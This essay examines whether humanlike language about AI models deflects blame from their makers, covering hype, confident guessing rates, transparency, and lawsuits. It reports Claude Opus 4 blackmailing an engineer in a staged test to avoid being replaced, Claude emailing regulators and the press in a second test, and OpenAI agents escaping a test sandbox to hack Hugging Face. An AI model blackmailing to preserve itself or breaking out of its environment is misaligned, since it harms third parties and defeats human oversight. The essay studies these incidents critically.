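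Bender uses the phrase "citations to the future" for the habit of excusing a product's faults by promising that a later version will be better. She told KQED in autumn 2025 that nobody talks about cars that way, because a buyer doesn't accept 35 miles to the gallon on the grounds that a later model will get 50. A prediction at the time that agents would soon complete four in ten of these projects would have been an example of the habit, yet agents reached that rate in about a year. Judging a product by what it does now still makes sense for somebody deciding what to buy today, but it's a bad way for a government or a freelancer to decide what to prepare for.

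The warnings about reliability have proved much more accurate. Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional standard on more than half the projects, so a manager who replaced freelancers with it would often get worse work. Models also still respond confidently to questions they can't answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly.

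The 59% is the share of questions the model answered incorrectly out of those it didn't get right, not out of all the questions. If it got 60 out of 100 questions right, it would answer about 24 of the other 40 incorrectly and decline to answer about 16. A user who sees only the answers can't easily tell which 24 are wrong and may trust them, as Schwartz did in 2023. Impressive results elsewhere increase this risk, because a person who has heard that a model solves famous problems has more reason to trust it about a court case.

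However, the rate varies widely between models. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Frequent guessing is therefore a fault of particular products rather than something unavoidable in language models.

### When the product works

Some critics of the industry think arguing about capability was a mistake. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, agree that there is plenty of hype and that correcting false claims is important. But they point out that calling a tool hype is a technical claim that it can't do what its promoters say. They think most of the harm would remain even if all the hype disappeared.

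Blix and Glimmer give the example of the US State Department using AI to search social media for reasons to cancel visas. The software will certainly flag some people by mistake. Blix and Glimmer argue that these mistakes don't hinder a policy of deporting more people and frightening the rest into silence, and may even help it, since nobody can be sure of being safe. Bender and Hanna cite wrongful arrests based on facial recognition as a real harm that talk of doom obscures. Blix and Glimmer add that the software would still serve a police system they consider racist even if it never misidentified anyone.

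Blix and Glimmer's other main example is wages. Bender and Hanna treat the claim that AI will replace workers as advertising. Blix and Glimmer say that it is advertising to investors and employers, but a threat to workers. A machine that does a job somewhat worse than a worker can still hold down pay if it is cheaper, much as cheap furniture took customers from better furniture.

Progress in the models is a serious problem for critics who rely on the models being bad. A model that completes 41% of freelance projects to a professional standard is a much more credible threat to a freelancer than one that completes 2.5%, so progress that weakens the charge of hype also strengthens the worry about wages. But Blix and Glimmer underrate the practical value of correcting exaggerated claims. Bender told KQED that some managers sincerely believe AI tools will greatly increase productivity, and press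 their staff to use them. Accurate figures might change those managers' minds.

Blix and Glimmer also claim that AI models are "by design, incapable of not bullshitting", because they can't tell their text from the world it describes. But a later model, Gemini 4 Argon, nearly always avoided guessing on the test questions it couldn't answer correctly. It can therefore avoid bullshitting, whether or not it has a concept of truth.

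## Does it take responsibility away from the makers?

Critics argue that describing a model as mysterious deflects responsibility from its makers, a charge that better models don't answer. In the critics' account, the problem starts when a writer makes the model the subject of the sentence, so that "Anthropic's testers got Claude to write a threat" becomes "Claude blackmailed an engineer". Readers then ask why Claude would do that, and the usual answer is that nobody knows, because a model is a "black box", a device whose inner workings nobody can see. After that, it seems pointless to ask what the company trained the model on, what instructions it wrote or why it released the product, even though people at the company know the answers.

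### What is unknown and what is secret

Salvaggio (2025) makes the most careful version of this argument in *The Black Box Myth*. He accepts that the weights are hard to interpret, and that in this sense Amodei is right to say companies don't understand what they have made. But he thinks the industry uses this real ignorance to hide things it does understand. Transparency, unlike interpretability, only requires a company to publish what it already has: its training data, its standards for judging those data, its rules for altering text that enters or leaves the model, and its system prompt, the hidden instructions it places before each conversation. Salvaggio calls these "design decisions".

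One of his examples is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk promised would be a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to understand the universe. According to Salvaggio, Grok was a standard language model with a distinctive line in its system prompt, which told it to give "truthful and based insights" ("based" is slang for unafraid to offend) and to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. A user puzzled by Grok's opinions might have blamed an unfathomable network, even though a person had written that instruction in ordinary English.

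Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, makes the stronger accusation that AI companies create gaps in knowledge that protect their power and help them evade accountability. In an April 2025 lecture, she called this "algorithmic agnotology", the strategic manufacture of ignorance at scale, and compared the companies to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which sowed doubt among the public, according to Society + Technology at UW's *Tech Policy Lab’s Distinguished Lecture emphasizes policies can offset AI’s agnotology*. The comparison is fair where a company withholds data or test results. It fits badly for ignorance about how a model's weights work, because Anthropic pays researchers to reduce that ignorance and publishes much of what they find.

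Salvaggio complained in 2025 that people outside the industry don't know what rules the models follow. Anthropic has since published some of its rules. Claude's "constitution", released in January 2026, describes in 84 pages the values and behaviour the company wants. Language Log notes that Anthropic calls it a crucial part of training. The document discloses a design decision, though not the data Claude learned from.

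The constitution is the main target of Ted Chiang's Atlantic essay, *No, Artificial Intelligence is not Conscious*, because Anthropic wrote it with Claude as the primary audience and treats Claude's moral status as uncertain. Chiang warns that people who mistake fluent text for moral agency will hold the wrong parties responsible, since no court can fine or imprison a program. One of the constitution's lead authors has compared Claude to a child. Chiang replies that parents usually pay for what their children break, and that Anthropic could volunteer to accept product liability for Claude, which would mean paying for harm it causes. He finds no sign in the constitution that Anthropic will do so. Whether it accepts liability is a better test of its sincerity than its choice of words. But the constitution shows that a company can use creature language and disclose its decisions in the same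 document.

### The blackmail test

Salvaggio's main example is a test that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another model, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair.

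Salvaggio says that news outlets such as Axios reported the blackmail test dramatically and reminded readers that the models are black boxes. In his view, the testers had "set the stage for drama". They gave the model a threat, a compromising secret and only two options, and "unsurprisingly" it wrote blackmail 84% of the time.

Anthropic's system card for the model confirms most of this. The testers designed the scenario so that the model's only options were to blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. They also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Salvaggio doesn't mention that instruction, though it supports his argument.

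Other details in the card weaken Salvaggio's argument. He writes that the model "inevitably" produced the threats, but in 16% of runs it did not, and Anthropic reports that earlier models resorted to blackmail less often. A staged scenario can't explain why one model threatened the engineer more often than another. The rate also depended on what the emails said about the replacement. It was 84% when they stated that the replacement would share the model's values, and higher when they implied that it would not. Salvaggio is right that a model produces text to suit its prompt, but that explanation wouldn't have let anyone predict these differences.

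So part of the behaviour was unexplained. This doesn't excuse Anthropic, because it trained both Opus 4 and the earlier models. If a new car's brakes fail more often than the old model's did, the manufacturer is responsible even before its engineers find out why.

The card also complicates the claim that creature language hides the makers' choices. In it, Anthropic writes of the model's "odds of survival" and of earlier models that "choose to blackmail", but in the same passage it explains how its testers made blackmail the only way out. Salvaggio could show that the scene was staged because Anthropic had said so. Readers who saw only the news coverage were much more likely to miss that it was staged.

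Salvaggio discusses a second test, in which Claude comes across better. Researchers told Claude to "act boldly in service of your values" and had it process records from an invented drug trial. It wrote emails to the government and the news site ProPublica, reporting that the trial's researchers had covered up patients' deaths. Salvaggio points out that "act boldly" is a command, which is a reason not to take the emails as a sign of conscience.

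In *The Ghost in the Grammar*, the philosopher Mariana Lins Costa (2026) argues that anthropomorphism influences how AI safety researchers build their tests as well as how they interpret them. This is plausible in this test, because the affair and the looming replacement are plot devices that make sense only for a character with motives. A staged test can still be useful. Carmakers learn about a car by staging crashes, as long as nobody mistakes the crash for ordinary driving.

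### The dispute over "civilizations"

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke out of the test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). A commentator in Fortune (2026) soon complained that phrases like "going rogue" and "escape" were convenient for the companies because they made the agents seem autonomous.

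The argument grew much more intense on 29 August, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (2026), an account of the incident in what he called plain English. It presents the incident as the history of three secret AI civilizations, each rising after the last one fell. Patel named two of the agents Philip and Alexander, and wrote that agents "became giddy with excitement" and "died trying".

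Within a day, the neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account "dangerously misleading". *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the core of his criticism. Seth wrote that such language would "distract attention from the lax sandboxing and evaluation protocols" (sandboxing means running risky software in a closed-off environment) that let the hack happen. He added that it would lead people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and would encourage calls for AI rights. The economist Christian Catalini blamed competition between the labs, which he said gives researchers an incentive to put progress ahead of security. He said talk of what the agents wanted "points attention at the wrong problem and the wrong solution".

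In an addendum quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, Patel replied that he would call an alien species a civilization if it behaved this way, and that nobody could make sense of the agents' behaviour without words for intention and collaboration. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel with the essay, said much the same in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI*. Patel and Mallen answer the charge that Patel exaggerated what the agents did, but not the complaint that he drew attention away from OpenAI.

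In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke responds to that complaint by asking us to imagine that a group of overenthusiastic OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face. We would blame OpenAI without first having to show that the interns lacked minds. He concludes that whether the agents are humanlike and whether the company is at fault are "entirely unrelated".

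Goedecke is right about the logic, since employers commonly answer for what their staff do at work, even though staff are human. But the critics are worried about where people direct their attention, and his example is less reassuring on that point. Banks' talk of "rogue traders" encourages people to blame one employee instead of asking who was supposed to be supervising.

Too little anthropomorphism could also make developers careless. In *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (2026), Hurley reports an argument by Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, that people who think of these systems only as tools will expect them to be more passive and less clever than they are. A developer with that expectation would probably build weaker safeguards. Hurley found that opinions didn't divide neatly by employer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the temptation to use human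 terms understandable but said that the technology is a tool. But Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, thinks OpenAI encouraged anthropomorphism by reporting on the events as if the models were the main actors.

In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio applies his earlier argument to the incident. OpenAI had turned off the model's safety mechanisms for the test, and he thinks a company that trains a model to find security holes should expect it to find them. He says that people who leave out such decisions are left with a "system from nowhere". He adds that OpenAI didn't monitor the agents.

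That last point seems to be wrong, and the truth looks worse for OpenAI. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) builds a timeline from the company's own disclosures. Monitoring tools did raise alerts. Staff decided the test didn't need to stop, and after a more serious alert they made partial fixes and restarted it. By this account, about nine weeks passed between the first warning sign and the end of the experiments. Judging these decisions by people at OpenAI doesn't require interpreting any of the model's weights.

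Nguyen and colleagues fear that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved risk "building the company's defense for it". The company can then present the incident as a novel event that nobody could have anticipated. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, also thinks the "rogue" framing obscures OpenAI's responsibility. He and Samir Passi call the agents' freedom "delegated discretion", a term that makes the source of that freedom clear. The agents could choose how to pursue their task because OpenAI had set the test up that way.

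Talk of rogue agents and civilizations didn't stop the authorities from investigating and suing OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues themselves report that by early November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and attorneys general in several states were looking into the incident. Two senators had announced a bill to make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) observes that the agents belonged to OpenAI, "so California knew whom to sue". Lopez runs a group called the AI Rights Institute and is not hostile to taking AI agents seriously. The wording may still affect which questions investigators ask.

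### An experiment on credit and blame

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such wording changes whom ordinary readers blame. It began with a portrait that Christie's sold in 2018 for $432,500. A Paris art collective had selected, printed and marketed the picture, apparently using lightly altered code by a 19-year-old programmer, Robbie Barrat, but the auction house said that an artificial intelligence had created it. The collective received all the money.

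In the first of two studies, participants read a story about the making of an AI artwork that either sold at a prestigious auction house or led to a fine for breaking copyright law. They then rated how much responsibility the AI and several people bore, and answered questions about how humanlike the AI seemed. Those who rated the AI as more humanlike than the median participant did gave it an average responsibility score of 4.75, compared with 3.03 among the rest. This is a correlation, and the two groups may have differed in other ways that explain the gap.

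The second study, with about 320 participants to judge from the reported statistics, varied the description. Some people read about a tool that an artist used, and others about an AI artist that acted on its own. Four kinds of people were involved in the story:

- a technologist, who created the learning algorithm
- an artist, who used the algorithm to produce a trained model
- a curator, who picked the final image and took it to auction
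- a crowd, whose work supplied the training images

Participants who read about an AI artist held the AI more responsible and the human artist less responsible, as the critics would expect, but they also held the technologist more responsible. When participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the people, those who read about an AI artist likewise assigned more to the technologist and less to the human artist. The wording made no clear difference for the curator or the crowd.

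Humanlike language shifted responsibility away from the artist, partly onto the person who built the technology. This is some evidence against the view that such language protects the makers, but it doesn't settle the question, because an AI company both creates the algorithm, like the technologist, and uses it to train a model, like the artist. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger for a company like OpenAI. The language seems most likely to benefit a customer who uses a finished model and then says that the AI did it.

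The study has other limits. Epstein and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and tested only one method of making AI art. The two stories differed in what the AI did as well as in how they described it, so the researchers couldn't isolate the effect of the wording. A copyright fine is also a much milder harm than a hack or a death. Epstein and colleagues cite another experiment, on self-driving cars, that gives the critics more support. People thought it more permissible for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver to, because they held the car responsible. But that experiment compared a machine with a person rather than two descriptions of the same machine.

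### What the language does in court

Admitting that you don't understand your own product can increase your responsibility for it. Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care against harms it could foresee. A company that has warned for years that its models behave unpredictably will struggle to claim surprise when one does. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, calls it "spectacularly negligent" to give agents hacking tools and let them run for days unwatched. That charge is more serious if the company believed the agents might be dangerous.

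The word "creature" may be a poor choice for a company that wants to avoid blame. Under the traditional common-law rule, the keeper of a wild animal must pay for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful. The rule covers animals, not software, but it shows that people can believe a creature is dangerous and still hold its owner liable. Clark likewise wants the public to force companies like his to disclose more.

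Plaintiffs are now asking courts to hold developers responsible. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. In the second allegation they describe the chatbot as the one acting, as critics of creature language would fear, but they are suing OpenAI. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

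On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed another suit, against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, under California's laws on unfair business practices. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), the suit cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

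Any of these lawsuits could fail. A general warning that AI is unpredictable doesn't prove that a company should have foreseen a particular injury, and a defendant could argue that the harm was unforeseeable because nobody understands the models. If a court accepted that argument, critics would have their clearest example yet of a company avoiding liability because its models are considered mysterious. A court could instead treat the warnings as proof that the company knew the risk, which would make the company easier to hold liable.
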